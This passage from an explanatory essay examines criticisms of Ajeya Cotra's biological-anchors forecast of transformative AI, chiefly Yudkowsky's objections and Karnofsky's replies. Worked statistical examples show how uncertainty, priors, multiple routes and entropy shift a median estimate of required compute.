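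Other errors would make Cotra's dates too early, since developers who can afford the compute may still lack suitable data or training environments. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes passages in which she expects her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because datasets, robustness testing or regulation could hold developers back. In the long term, such as by 2075, she expects it to underestimate the chance, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. Some of her technical advisers were still fairly confident that her probabilities were too low overall.

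She concluded that the output was best read as "a rough central estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive, neither especially cautious nor especially bold. She acknowledged that she had reached this view by mentally combining "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a fully principled analysis would have treated separately. Her view that these considerations cancel out is therefore a judgement that nobody can check by adding them up.

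Whether the median is right also depends on timing. If the model gives too high a probability for 2025 and too low a probability for 2075, its probability must be right for some year in between. For the median to be right, that year has to be close to 2052. If better methods arrive quickly and that year is 2035, the model's probability for 2052 will already be too low, and the true median will be earlier. Yudkowsky expects an error of this kind.

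Together, these corrections would also narrow Cotra's distribution of dates, whereas Humbali's would widen it. Bottlenecks make the earliest dates less likely and new methods make the latest ones less likely, while the median would stay about the same.

The errors also cancel less well for required compute than for dates. A shortage of data or a slow regulator can delay transformative AI without increasing the compute it needs, while more efficient methods reduce both the compute needed and the wait. So even if 2052 were the right median date, the median for required compute could still be too high, with other delays making up the difference. A forecaster who uses the compute figure without the rest of Cotra's reasoning leaves out much of what was supposed to offset such an overestimate.

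Cotra did something similar within the compute estimate. She thought there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, such as using smaller populations and giving clearer signals of which animals were fitter, and these were reasons to put the evolution anchor below 10^41. But she might also have undercounted evolution's computation, for example by leaving out the precursors of neurons, and some machine-learning researchers would want a higher figure. She left the median unchanged and called this "an easy fudge". She did not estimate how large the errors in either direction might be, so they may not cancel. This does little harm in her report because the evolution anchor has a weight of 10%.

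### Error outside the model

Filan asked Cotra which was larger, the model's own error bars on when transformative AI would come or the further error that would arise if the whole model were an overestimate or an underestimate. Cotra thought the error outside the model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside it, since her distribution for required compute already spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

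If the outside error is equally likely to go either way, she has good reason not to worry much about it. Suppose the 22 orders are a 90% interval on a bell curve, which makes the standard deviation 6.7 orders. An independent outside error with a standard deviation of three orders would widen the interval only to about 24. With an interval this wide, even a misplaced centre matters little. If the right forecast has the same spread but a centre three orders away, her expected log score drops by about 0.1 nats. The same mistake would lower the expected score of a forecaster with a standard deviation of two orders by about 1.1 nats.

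But Filan had asked about dates, and Cotra answered in orders of magnitude of compute. A date also depends on how fast supply grows, and a wide interval for required compute does not cover mistakes about that growth. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's distribution for required compute but replaces her other assumptions, where possible, with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. This moves the median date from 2050 to around 2090. Mistakes about supply can also make the estimated date too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, algorithms went on to improve by 200% a year, when Cotra had expected about 30%.

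Her answer also covers only the width. A wide spread is no evidence that the centre is right.

### Karnofsky's defence of a soft bound

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the same numbers while conceding most of the criticisms of them. He thinks that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI through the kind of brute-force training whose compute requirements Cotra estimated, and that compute probably isn't the only major obstacle. He contrasts her method with climate models, in which scientists try to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and then combine their best guesses. Cotra's framework leaves out identifiable factors that will almost certainly matter, so he doesn't use it to pick the most likely year.

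Karnofsky uses Cotra's projections to judge which forecasts would be surprising. On those projections, developers will be able to afford enormous training runs by 2060, with models ten times the size of a human brain and tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. They will also have had 40 years to find better algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would be at least mildly surprised if they had not built transformative AI by then. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and he would be significantly surprised if they still had not built it.

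If brute force would succeed with a given amount of compute, that amount is an upper bound on what developers need, even if they use a different method. The bound holds only if brute force would work, because the compute a failed method would use puts no limit on what a successful one needs. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* accepts that the exact design of GPT-3 might not be enough, but considers something not too different from it a strong contender, given decades of further innovation. Cotra makes the same judgement in putting 80% on the long-horizon anchor, or something requiring less compute, being enough, though she could see how someone might put it at one in three. At one in three, the anchor's compute estimate would no longer be a useful upper bound.

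### Whether a soft upper bound can be a median

One number cannot be both a soft upper bound and a median on the same evidence. In Cotra's distribution, the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is a soft upper bound, because she gives a roughly 80% chance that the requirement is lower. The remaining 20% or so comes from half of the evolution anchor's 10% weight, the 10% she reserves for higher requirements, and the upper tails of some anchors with lower estimates.

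The distinction changes what a forecaster should do when she becomes less certain. Suppose she treats 10^43 as a soft upper bound, with an 80% chance that the truth is below it. If her distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, her median is 10^41.3. If she then doubts her method more and widens the standard deviation to 4.47, but keeps the 80%, her median falls by about two orders of magnitude, to 10^39.2. If she also doubts whether the bound holds, she should lower the 80%, which moves the median back up. Under Humbali's rule, she would leave the median at 10^43 in either case, which would be right only if she no longer believed that 10^43 was a bound.

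A forecaster can still end up with her median at a soft upper bound if other considerations push her estimate up. Karnofsky does this when he estimates the date of transformative AI. He says that on most topics, if he would be mildly surprised by something not happening, he would give it a 60–65% chance. But he thinks people who predict transformative AI have a burden of proof, so he lowers his probability that it arrives by 2060 to about 50%, which happens to make 2060 his median.

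The burden of proof should affect the median only if it reflects a belief about when transformative AI is likely to arrive. A reason to speak cautiously in public does not make the event less likely. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* suggests that the burden of proof does reflect such a belief, because it describes Cotra's report as a tool for moving people away from the conventional feeling that transformative AI is nowhere close. On this reading, the burden of proof is a prior that favours late dates, and the bound is evidence that pulls the forecast earlier. Combining the two is legitimate, but someone who starts from a different prior should end up with a different median.

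The reply more or less accepts this. It says that people who already expect AI soon, for reasons unrelated to biological anchors, will find no positive argument in the report for changing their minds. It also mentions several people who drew on the report and got medians no more than 15 years away. Karnofsky would be sympathetic to anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 between 25% and 75%. Someone at 25% thinks it will probably arrive after 2060, and someone at 75% thinks it will probably arrive before then, so people can reasonably disagree even about whether 2060 is a bound. This claim is much looser than the claim that 2060 is the centre, and easier to defend.

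### A central estimate in later use

Forecasters were still using Cotra's 2020 figures for required compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI automation could affect the economy. One input is the compute needed to train systems that can automate every task, which defaults to 10^36.5 FLOP and ranges from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI describes the default as a rough central estimate taken from Cotra and says the range reflects her distribution.

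The default is one or two orders of magnitude above the point where Cotra's weights reach 50%. The range is much narrower than her 22 orders of magnitude, and it starts above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of her weight. Epoch AI assigns no probability to the range, so it is a range of settings for users to try, not a credible interval.

The figure also changed meaning between Cotra's estimate and *GATE*. Cotra estimated the compute required for a transformative model, which could have gaps in its abilities. Epoch AI wants an estimate for automating all tasks, which is a reason to raise the number. But Cotra assumed the algorithms of 2020, and *GATE* counts effective compute from the start of 2025. Epoch AI cites algorithmic progress of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which would be a reason to lower the number by two orders of magnitude,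 from 10^36.5 FLOP in 2020 terms to about 10^34.5 in 2025 terms. The two changes may partly cancel, but Epoch AI does not say that it adjusted for either.

Users can change the setting, which greatly affects how far away full automation appears. Epoch AI puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The requirement for full automation is 10.8 orders of magnitude above that at the default, 7.3 at the bottom of the range and 15.3 at the top.

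## The case that the direction of error can be predicted

Yudkowsky finds Humbali's claim that the error in 10^43 could equally go either way even more ludicrous than the figure itself. In the 2020 scene of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Eliezer character says he rejected the number in 2006 because it was absurdly large. The character who represents Open Philanthropy suspects him of hindsight, because by 2020 everyone knew about gradient descent, and asks whether he had foreseen in 2006 that developers would use it. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors, which takes far less computation than evolving programs by trial and error.

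Re-running evolution appealed to people because it didn't require knowing how to design a mind. Yudkowsky argues that a method that assumes total ignorance is likely to need an extremely large amount of compute, so almost anything researchers learn about minds should point them to a method that needs less. He calls knowledge "a ratchet that usually only turns one way". A forecaster can therefore expect the required compute to fall without knowing which discovery will lower it.

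Developers also have strong reasons to look for ways to use less compute. Yudkowsky's example is mixture-of-experts, a technique for building a network out of smaller specialised parts. He doubted that it would lead anywhere, but he was sure that three decades of intensive research would produce something like it. Many of the largest language models now use mixture-of-experts.

Cotra accounted for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed for a given task would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that, at this rate, 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), partly supports each side. With modern algorithms, a chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about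 one-fiftieth of the winner's compute, a modest gain for two decades of work. But practically no amount of compute would bring the 1995 program up to the 2015 standard. Human-level AI is more like the second case, because it requires an ability that older methods have never reached.

The ratchet lowers the compute requirement without showing that an earlier estimate was wrong. If 10^43 FLOP is what human-level AI would take with the methods of 2006, later discoveries don't make the figure too high. Those discoveries count as growth in effective compute, so a forecaster who also lowered her median because of them would be counting them twice. The figure is a predictable overestimate if it stands for the compute developers will actually use when they succeed, or if methods that needed less compute than evolution were already within reach in 2006. Somebody on the Internet seems to have meant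 the compute developers will actually use, since he went straight from the number to the conclusion that AGI was far off.

### From the cost of evolution towards the cost of one brain

For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests two anchors instead of one. The higher is the computation evolution used to invent brains, and the lower is the computation needed to run a single brain. In 1960, perhaps, researchers knew so little that their most efficient way to use an unlimited computer would have been a vast evolutionary tournament requiring 10^43 operations. Gradient descent then lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, to roughly 10^33. He expects further discoveries to keep moving it towards the lower anchor.

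The compute needed to run a brain is a rate, so comparing it with a total requires choosing a period of time. Alexander uses a human childhood for the lower anchor. Cotra's figure for a brain from birth to age 32 is 10^24 FLOP before her adjustments, which is 19 orders of magnitude below the upper anchor of 10^43 FLOP. If a forecaster had no idea where in that range the requirement would fall and spread her probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, her median would be about 10^33.5 FLOP. She would be very uncertain, but almost entirely about how far below 10^43 FLOP the requirement lies.

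Yudkowsky doesn't think the lower anchor is a floor either. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do one after another. A fast sequential machine can simulate a slow parallel one without extra operations, but the reverse is not generally true. Transistors are also more precise than synapses. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation, though this is weaker evidence because a machine can waste energy without wasting operations.

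In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepts that much more efficient minds may be possible in principle but wouldn't bet on developers building one soon. He doubts that AGI, if it arrives in the coming decades, will have software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's. He also thinks it is a mistake to be confident that a new paradigm will have replaced deep learning by 2040. Deep learning had already produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspects the field changed direction more often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

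Yudkowsky himself calls the picture "nothing but a clever argument" for getting slightly better answers from people who are making a mistake. He advises against estimating how fast the requirement will move between the anchors, partly because researchers at the leading laboratories may know things that outsiders don't. The picture therefore gives a forecaster a reason to lower her median from 10^43, but no way to work out how far.

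### Conservation of expected evidence

If the forecaster can foresee that she will lower her estimate, she should lower it now. Yudkowsky had set out the general rule years earlier in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Before someone looks at a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards must equal the probability she holds already. Let H be any claim and E any observation that she may or may not make. The proof takes two lines:

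P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line splits the ways H could be true into those in which she observes E and those in which she doesn't. The second rewrites each part as the probability of the observation multiplied by her belief in H after making it. Her present belief is therefore a weighted average of her possible future beliefs.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. But if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life must be evidence against it. If the court knew that either finding would make it more confident of guilt, it should have been more confident before it investigated.

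Suppose a forecaster's median estimate of the compute required for the first human-level AI is 10^43 FLOP, so she gives a 50% probability that it will take less. She thinks there is an 80% chance that researchers will find a promising alternative to evolutionary search within ten years, which would raise that probability to 60%. Her current 50% is consistent with this only if a decade without such a discovery would lower it to 10%, since 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If she would lower it only to 40%, her expected future probability is 56%, and that should be her probability today. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, her median would then be about 10^42.7 FLOP.

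In the dialogue, Yudkowsky describes learning about a subject and realising afterwards that almost any specific fact would have moved his view in the same direction. He thinks 10^43 was an estimate of this kind. However, the rule allows a forecaster to think that good news is more likely than bad. The mean of her exponent can stay at 43 if she sees a 90% chance of lowering it by 1 and a 10% chance of raising it by 9. Anyone defending Humbali's median this way would have to say what the rare but enormous bad news might be. One candidate is the discovery that every method that needs little compute stops improving far short of human ability.

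The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim and to the mean, but not always to the median. If a forecaster gives 10^42 FLOP a 51% chance and 10^50 a 49% chance, her median is 10^42. When she learns which is true, her median exponent will either stay at 42 or rise to 50, so its expected value is 45.9, even though her present median is correct. For a symmetric distribution, the mean and the median are the same, and an expected change in the exponent does show that the centre is wrong.

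### One cheap route or five necessary components

Even if each method's compute requirement is equally uncertain in both directions, as Humbali could still say after granting all of this, the overall requirement would not be. If several methods would work, developers need only the one that requires the least compute, and the lowest of several uncertain requirements is usually lower than a typical one.

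Suppose there are five independent routes to human-level AI, any of which would be enough. For each route, the forecaster's estimate of the compute required is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10^43 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The least demanding route needs more than 10^43 FLOP only if all five do, and the chance of that is one in 32, or about 3%. The new median is the amount that all five exceed with a probability of one half, so each route must exceed it with a probability of 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. That amount is 1.13 standard deviations below the centre of each curve, so the median requirement is 2.3 orders of magnitude lower, at 10^40.7 FLOP.

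If she becomes less sure about each route and doubles its standard deviation to four, the overall median falls by 4.5 orders of magnitude, to 10^38.5. Her uncertainty about each route is symmetric, but increasing it lowers her overall median. With two routes, the median falls by 1.1 orders when the standard deviation is two and by 2.2 when it is four, and with ten routes it falls by 3.0 and 6.0.

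The median instead rises by the same 2.3 or 4.5 orders of magnitude if human-level AI needs all of five components, such as memory and planning, and the one that takes the most compute sets the requirement. (Adding up the compute for all five would raise the total by at most another factor of five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.) A forecaster will therefore tend to place her median below 10^43 if she thinks one good method would be enough, and above it if she thinks many separate problems must all be solved.

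Both effects shrink if the compute requirements tend to be high or low together, as they would if every estimate relied on the same figure for the brain. With a correlation of one, all five routes need the same amount of compute, so choosing among them doesn't reduce the requirement. The table gives the approximate shift, downwards for five alternative routes and upwards for five necessary components.

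| Correlation between costs | Shift with a standard deviation of 2 (orders of magnitude) | Shift with a standard deviation of 4 (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the uncertainty particular to each route moves the median. Suppose all five routes share an unknown offset with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, and each also has its own scatter with a standard deviation of two. The forecaster's interval for any one route then has a standard deviation of 4.47 orders, the same as the widened interval around 10^43, but her median falls by only 2.3 orders. Humbali is right that a shared offset widens the forecast without moving it, but he wrongly treats every kind of doubt as a shared offset.

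Real projects probably involve both alternative methods and required components. Suppose AI needs five components and developers have five independent ways to build each one, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude in the compute each way requires. If developers can pick the way that needs the least compute for each component, the median falls by about 0.8 orders of magnitude. If they must instead choose among five complete designs and can't combine parts from different ones, the median rises by 0.8. The number of components and options is the same in both cases, so the direction depends on whether researchers can take a good idea from one approach and use it in another, which they often can in machine learning.

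### Whether a predictable overestimate must be an upper bound

In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character finds a tension in Yudkowsky's position and asks whether he has to choose between two claims. The Eliezer character has just denied that Cotra's calculation gives even a soft upper bound, because he suspects that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Yet he also says that her forecast is predictably too late. If her method would work, her estimate is a soft upper bound, and other methods will probably need less compute. If it might well fail, the true requirement could be higher than her estimate, and nobody can say in advance that the estimate is too high.

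He admits that "there's some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. He now says that biological estimates reveal very little about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own model of AI progress suggests that Cotra's dates are too late. This removes the inconsistency, but it weakens the case for a directional error, because the direction now comes from his model and not from a flaw in her estimate. The argument gives someone who doesn't share his model no reason to move her median.

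The character's logic is sound, since expecting an estimate to be too high means thinking that the truth probably lies below it. The calculation with five routes assumes that every route works. If each has only a 50% chance of working, the median falls by 1.3 orders of magnitude instead of 2.3, given a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. At about 26%, the median doesn't move. Below that it rises, because the chance that no route works keeps growing.

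Yudkowsky made this concession about Cotra's 2050 forecast. His claim about 10^43 is easier to defend, because evolution did produce human intelligence, whereas nobody in 2021 knew whether a brain-sized neural network would. He can consistently say that 10^43 was a predictable overestimate and that the direction of Cotra's error was harder to see. But he then has to accept 10^43 as a soft upper bound, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the figure is irrelevant. Karnofsky replied that it is "perfectly reasonable" to reject 10^43 as a median, but that he can't see how the number could be irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

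The Open Philanthropy character objects that in 1988 someone could have used the same argument to tell Moravec that engineers would find a way to build a mind with less compute than biology used, so AGI should arrive before 2010. The Eliezer character replies that he did call Moravec's figure an overestimate of the minimum compute needed, but that the figure was useless for predicting a date. He still gives the criticism some weight, and recalls that as a young man he owned a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005".

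Moravec erred in the other direction, underestimating the compute required. He based his estimate on the compute needed to run a brain, but the methods that later succeeded also use enormous amounts of compute for training. As Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors*, a new paradigm can therefore need more compute than a forecaster expected, and Yudkowsky has to argue that Cotra's error will be the opposite of Moravec's.

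The two cases are compatible if the likely direction of error depends on where an estimate starts. An estimate based on running one brain could be much too low because it omits the compute needed to produce that brain, while one based on all of evolution could be much too high because it assumes that designers know nothing. Cotra's overall median of about 3 × 10^34 is roughly 8.5 orders of magnitude below 10^43 and 10.5 above the lifetime figure of 10^24. A forecaster can tell little from that position about which way the median is wrong, and would need other evidence.

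### What the evolutionary figure leaves out

Evolution's success puts an upper limit on the required compute only if 10^43 operations covers everything needed to repeat it. The figure counts the operations that brains performed but leaves out the environment they responded to. A program that learns Go also has to simulate the board, which takes almost no compute, but simulating an ecosystem might take a great deal. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to develop it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* but found it hard to make progress.

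Cotra's 10^21 nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP/s between them, or 10^4 each. If simulating their surroundings took the same amount, the total would double, an increase of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. That would allow about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface, perhaps enough for some crude physics, but only 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10^11 FLOP/s, which is less than some simple video games use, Cotra's total would rise by seven orders of magnitude, from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP.

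Developers could train their models on text, mathematics or simple games instead of a copy of the Earth. These take very little compute to run, and Cotra thought the model would probably account for most of the compute even in a richer simulated world. But evolution shows only that intelligence can arise in an environment like the Earth's. The more developers simplify the environment, the less they can rely on evolution's success as evidence that their version will work.

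Another problem is that people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, they would look back on a history in which it did, and might wrongly conclude that a single run was enough. Repeating the process might then take about a million runs, which would add six orders of magnitude to the required compute. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this selection effect. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, they also estimated that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match the computation of evolution.

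Other evidence suggests that the count is too high. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate how much computation the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun could have supported. If living things had turned all of it into computation as efficiently as the human brain does, the total would be 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or 2 × 10^40 at the efficiency of the whole human body. They treat both as upper limits, because most of the energy went to much less efficient processors. Both totals are slightly below Cotra's 10^41 and more than two orders of magnitude below 10^43. But they limit only the computation that evolution performed, not the computation needed to simulate it. Simulating a physical process, such as a raindrop falling, can take many floating-point operations even if the process itself performs none.

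Repeating evolution could therefore take well over 10^43 FLOP. But this would keep the median at 10^43 only if methods that need less compute were also likely to fail. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that repeating evolution would take more than 10^43, and thinks this is independent of whether any method needing less would work. To give even odds that the required compute exceeds 10^43, she must also think there is a 62.5% chance that no method below 10^43 would succeed. That is far above the 10% that Cotra reserved for requirements beyond her own evolution anchor. On Cotra's view, the omitted compute makes 10^43 a less reliable upper bound but does not make it a good median.

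### The burden of proof

Karnofsky has a different reason for not moving a forecast as far as Yudkowsky would. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he lowers his probability of transformative AI by 2060 from 60–65% to 50% because he thinks people who predict such a dramatic event bear a burden of proof that is "significant though not overwhelming". He says that he and Cotra would have made a similar adjustment in 1990, giving a later date than Moravec's and one closer to the truth.

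The adjustment is fairly small, moving the median of a bell curve by 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations. A second independent route that was certain to work would move the median for compute by 0.54 standard deviations in the other direction, and five routes in total would move it by 1.13. Dates and compute are different quantities, so these shifts don't simply cancel, but an adjustment of this size could offset only a modest directional error.

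Karnofsky can also use conservation of expected evidence to check whether the adjustment reflects a real belief about AI. If he expects future evidence, on average, to bring his 50% back up to 60–65%, he should give the higher figure now.

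## The case that the estimate should not be the centre

A forecaster who lowers her median from 10^43 FLOP still uses that figure as her starting point. Yudkowsky separately objects to using the figure at all. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Eliezer character tells Humbali that every second of attention he gives the number is making him stupider. If the amount of computation evolution used is almost unrelated to the amount engineers will need, an interval around it won't help, however wide it is.

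### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers could supply a computer with that much power in the 1940s, but nobody uses that threshold to predict when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky argues that forecasts based on the brain's computation rely on the same inference with a different resource. If matching an AI's consumption to biology's were valid in general, it would be as valid for energy as for computation.

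People can see that the energy version is absurd because they know how brains and computers use energy. Neurons burn food to pump ions, while transistors interrupt a flow of electricity. People know far less about how a brain uses computation, and they don't know how the first AGI will use it. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison of computation looks reasonable only because of this ignorance, and quotes the saying that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". A forecaster needs a positive reason to think that two unknown quantities are close.

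In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander gives his own parody, in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he uses its diameter as his anchor and puts it at 350 kilometres, a tenth of the true figure. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long and ship lengths double every 18 years, so he expects spaceships in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. If he corrected the Moon's diameter or put a wide interval around it, his forecast would still take no account of rockets.

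Alexander sees a difference, though, because computation can substitute for understanding. Someone with no idea how to design a mind could in principle re-run evolution. He has the scientist reply that people could always stand a very long ship on its end and climb it into space. But unlike climbing a ship into space, evolution has actually worked, although it took a great deal of computation to produce intelligence.

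In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it were like the evidence for computation. He would want a measure of power that excluded waste, AI that kept improving as it used more power, and machines that had reached insect-like abilities at around an insect's level of power. He would also want there to be no better measure available. He thinks computation is a better measure because the main use of extra power is to do more computation. He also sees more reason to expect engineers to match the brain's efficiency with computation than with power.

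The point about insects can be partly checked. In the dialogue's 1988 scene, the Eliezer character says that if having biology's computing power made design easy, supercomputers should already be better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. In 2021, Karnofsky treated it as roughly true that machines with insect-like levels of computation had reached insect-like abilities. Both could be right about their own year. If so, computing power was not enough in 1988, and researchers also needed knowledge they gained later.

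Karnofsky's evidence supports comparing an AI with a brain of similar size. It gives much less support to the 10^43 estimate of required compute, because nobody has observed AI improving as developers re-ran more of evolution. His defence of that number supports it only as an upper bound, which gives no reason to put the median there.

### Several estimates of the wrong quantity

Cotra's report uses six biological figures instead of one, but Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't help. He imagines a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If someone calculates that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest people have an IQ of 190, the law implies that they will be able to destroy the world in 15 years. Even if the law were true, he argues, the figure of 200 would be worthless. Estimating it in five ways, putting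 wide intervals around each answer and blending them would not improve it.

Averaging several estimates narrows the interval only slightly when they all share the same unknown offset. Suppose a forecaster has six estimates that average 43 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Each has its own random error, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and all share an offset with a standard deviation of four. Her 90% interval extends 6.7 orders of magnitude each way, compared with 7.4 for a single estimate. If she wrongly treated the six as independent, it would extend only 3.0.

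Cotra avoided that mistake by blending her anchors and keeping the differences between them. Yudkowsky answers that if forecasters spread their bets widely enough, one bet may be right by coincidence. An interval of 22 orders of magnitude has a good chance of containing the true requirement whether or not the interval was based on biology.

### How a prior moves the centre

When the forecaster widened her interval and kept her median at 43, she relied on a flat prior. Suppose instead that she already had a view about x, the base-10 logarithm of required compute, in the form of a bell curve with centre p and standard deviation q. The estimate is m, and v is its total variance, including both scatter and unknown offset. After she combines the two, her distribution is a bell curve centred on

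(m·q² + p·v) / (q² + v)

Each centre is multiplied by the other's variance, so the less certain one counts for less.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30, q is 5 and m is 43. If she allows only for scatter, v is 4 and her new centre is 41.2. If she also allows for an unknown offset with a standard deviation of 4, v rises to 20 and the centre falls to 37.2. Her 90% interval moves from 38.2–44.3 to 31.7–42.7, which puts 10^43 just outside it. Her doubt has lowered her median by four orders of magnitude, even though, as Humbali supposes, she has no idea which way the estimate is wrong. As v grows without limit, the centre approaches p, which is 30 here.

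Widening the estimate's interval therefore leaves her centre unchanged only if her prior is flat or also centred on 43. Widening can move the centre up or down. If the estimate had been 10^28, the same increase in doubt would have raised her centre from 28.3 to 28.9.

The result also depends on how much she trusts her prior. The table gives the new centre for three kinds of prior, two of them centred on 30.

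| Variance of the estimate | Prior with a standard deviation of 5 | Prior with a standard deviation of 10 | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 43 |
| 20 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 43 |
| 100 | 32.6 | 36.5 | 43 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 30 | No forecast |

The middle column is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. A forecaster who admits that her prior is very vague should stay fairly close to 43, even after allowing for a large offset. To drop the figure altogether, she has to believe that it is far less informative than her vague prior, which is a strong claim about evolution and engineering. If her prior is flat, dropping the figure leaves her with no forecast.

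Yudkowsky does make the strong claim that the figure is irrelevant, which in statistical terms means that the calculation was just as likely to give 10^43 whatever the true requirement. A forecaster who is unsure whether he is right can split her probability between the two cases. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that the figure is relevant, with an error variance of 4, and a 20% chance that it is irrelevant, in which case she keeps her prior of 30 ± 5. Her median is then 40.6. With a 50% chance of relevance it is 38.2, and with a 20% chance it is 31.6. Lowering the chance of relevance from 80% to 20% therefore moves the median by nine orders of magnitude, much further than any plausible refinement of the figure would.

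The prior also helps explain why Yudkowsky calls 10^43 irrelevant while Karnofsky can't see how it could be. Suppose both accept it as a firm upper bound. Someone who expects AI soon, with a prior of 30 ± 5, already thought there was only a 0.5% chance of a higher requirement, so the bound hardly moves her median. For someone who thought AI might be centuries away, with a prior of 50 ± 10, the same bound lowers the median from 50 to about 38.

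### Where a prior could come from

The forecaster has to get her prior from something other than the biological figure, or she will count the figure twice. One source is the record of failure to develop AGI so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a framework by Tom Davidson that models the development of AGI as a sequence of trials, without reference to the brain.

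She could apply the same idea to compute by counting each tenfold increase in the largest training run as a trial. If she starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then after n failures her median is n + 1 further trials. Starting the count at 10^13 FLOP gives ten failures by GPT-3's 10^23, and a median requirement of 10^34. Starting at 10^3 gives twenty failures and a median of 10^44. Neither calculation involves biology, but the answer depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of when serious attempts began.

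Carl Shulman, in a comment on the dialogue, prefers a fairly flat prior over the orders of magnitude between present inputs and a level that should be more than enough. The evolutionary figure is then the obvious candidate for the top of the range rather than its centre. If the range runs from 10^23 to 10^43, the median is 10^33. If the top should be 10^48 instead, correcting it raises the median by 2.5 orders of magnitude, half the size of the error.

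Karnofsky starts from the conventional feeling that transformative AI is nowhere close. That feeling gives many readers a late prior, which makes Cotra's report more useful to them. Yudkowsky mostly relies on intuition. When the Open Philanthropy character says that a Bayesian has to get a probability distribution from somewhere, the Eliezer character agrees that his behaviour implies one, with a median well before 2050. But he says a wise forecaster will admit that such probabilities are intuitive and won't expect them to be very good.

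### Maximum entropy

Humbali makes a different argument about doubt at the end of the dialogue. The Eliezer character expects AGI earlier than Open Philanthropy does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years. Humbali takes this as a sign of overconfidence. He argues that the Eliezer character should spread his probability more evenly to the extent that he might be wrong, which would move his median later.

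Humbali measures the spread by entropy. If a forecaster gives year i a probability pᵢ, the entropy of her forecast in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A forecast's entropy is zero when the forecaster is certain of the year. For a fixed list of years, it is highest when she gives each year the same probability. A forecast spread evenly over 32 years has an entropy of 5 bits, and one spread evenly over 64 years has 6. Humbali's rule is that doubt should move a forecast towards maximum entropy.

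The Eliezer character asks Humbali about someone whose median is 50,000 years away. She might have reached it by noting that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI and guessing that it will take about as long again. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, her forecast has an entropy of about 17.6 bits, compared with 6.9 for a median of 30 years, so by Humbali's measure she is far less confident. Yet she gives a 98.6% chance that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits he would call overconfident.

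With a constant yearly chance of AGI, each doubling of the median adds one bit of entropy, so a forecaster who kept following Humbali's rule would move her predicted date later indefinitely. davidad explains in *davidad's shortform* that the rule has no stopping point because time has no upper limit, so she can always spread her probability more thinly. Setting a limit doesn't fix the rule, because reversing the order of the years would change a great deal, whereas swapping two cards in a shuffled deck changes nothing about what a player knows.

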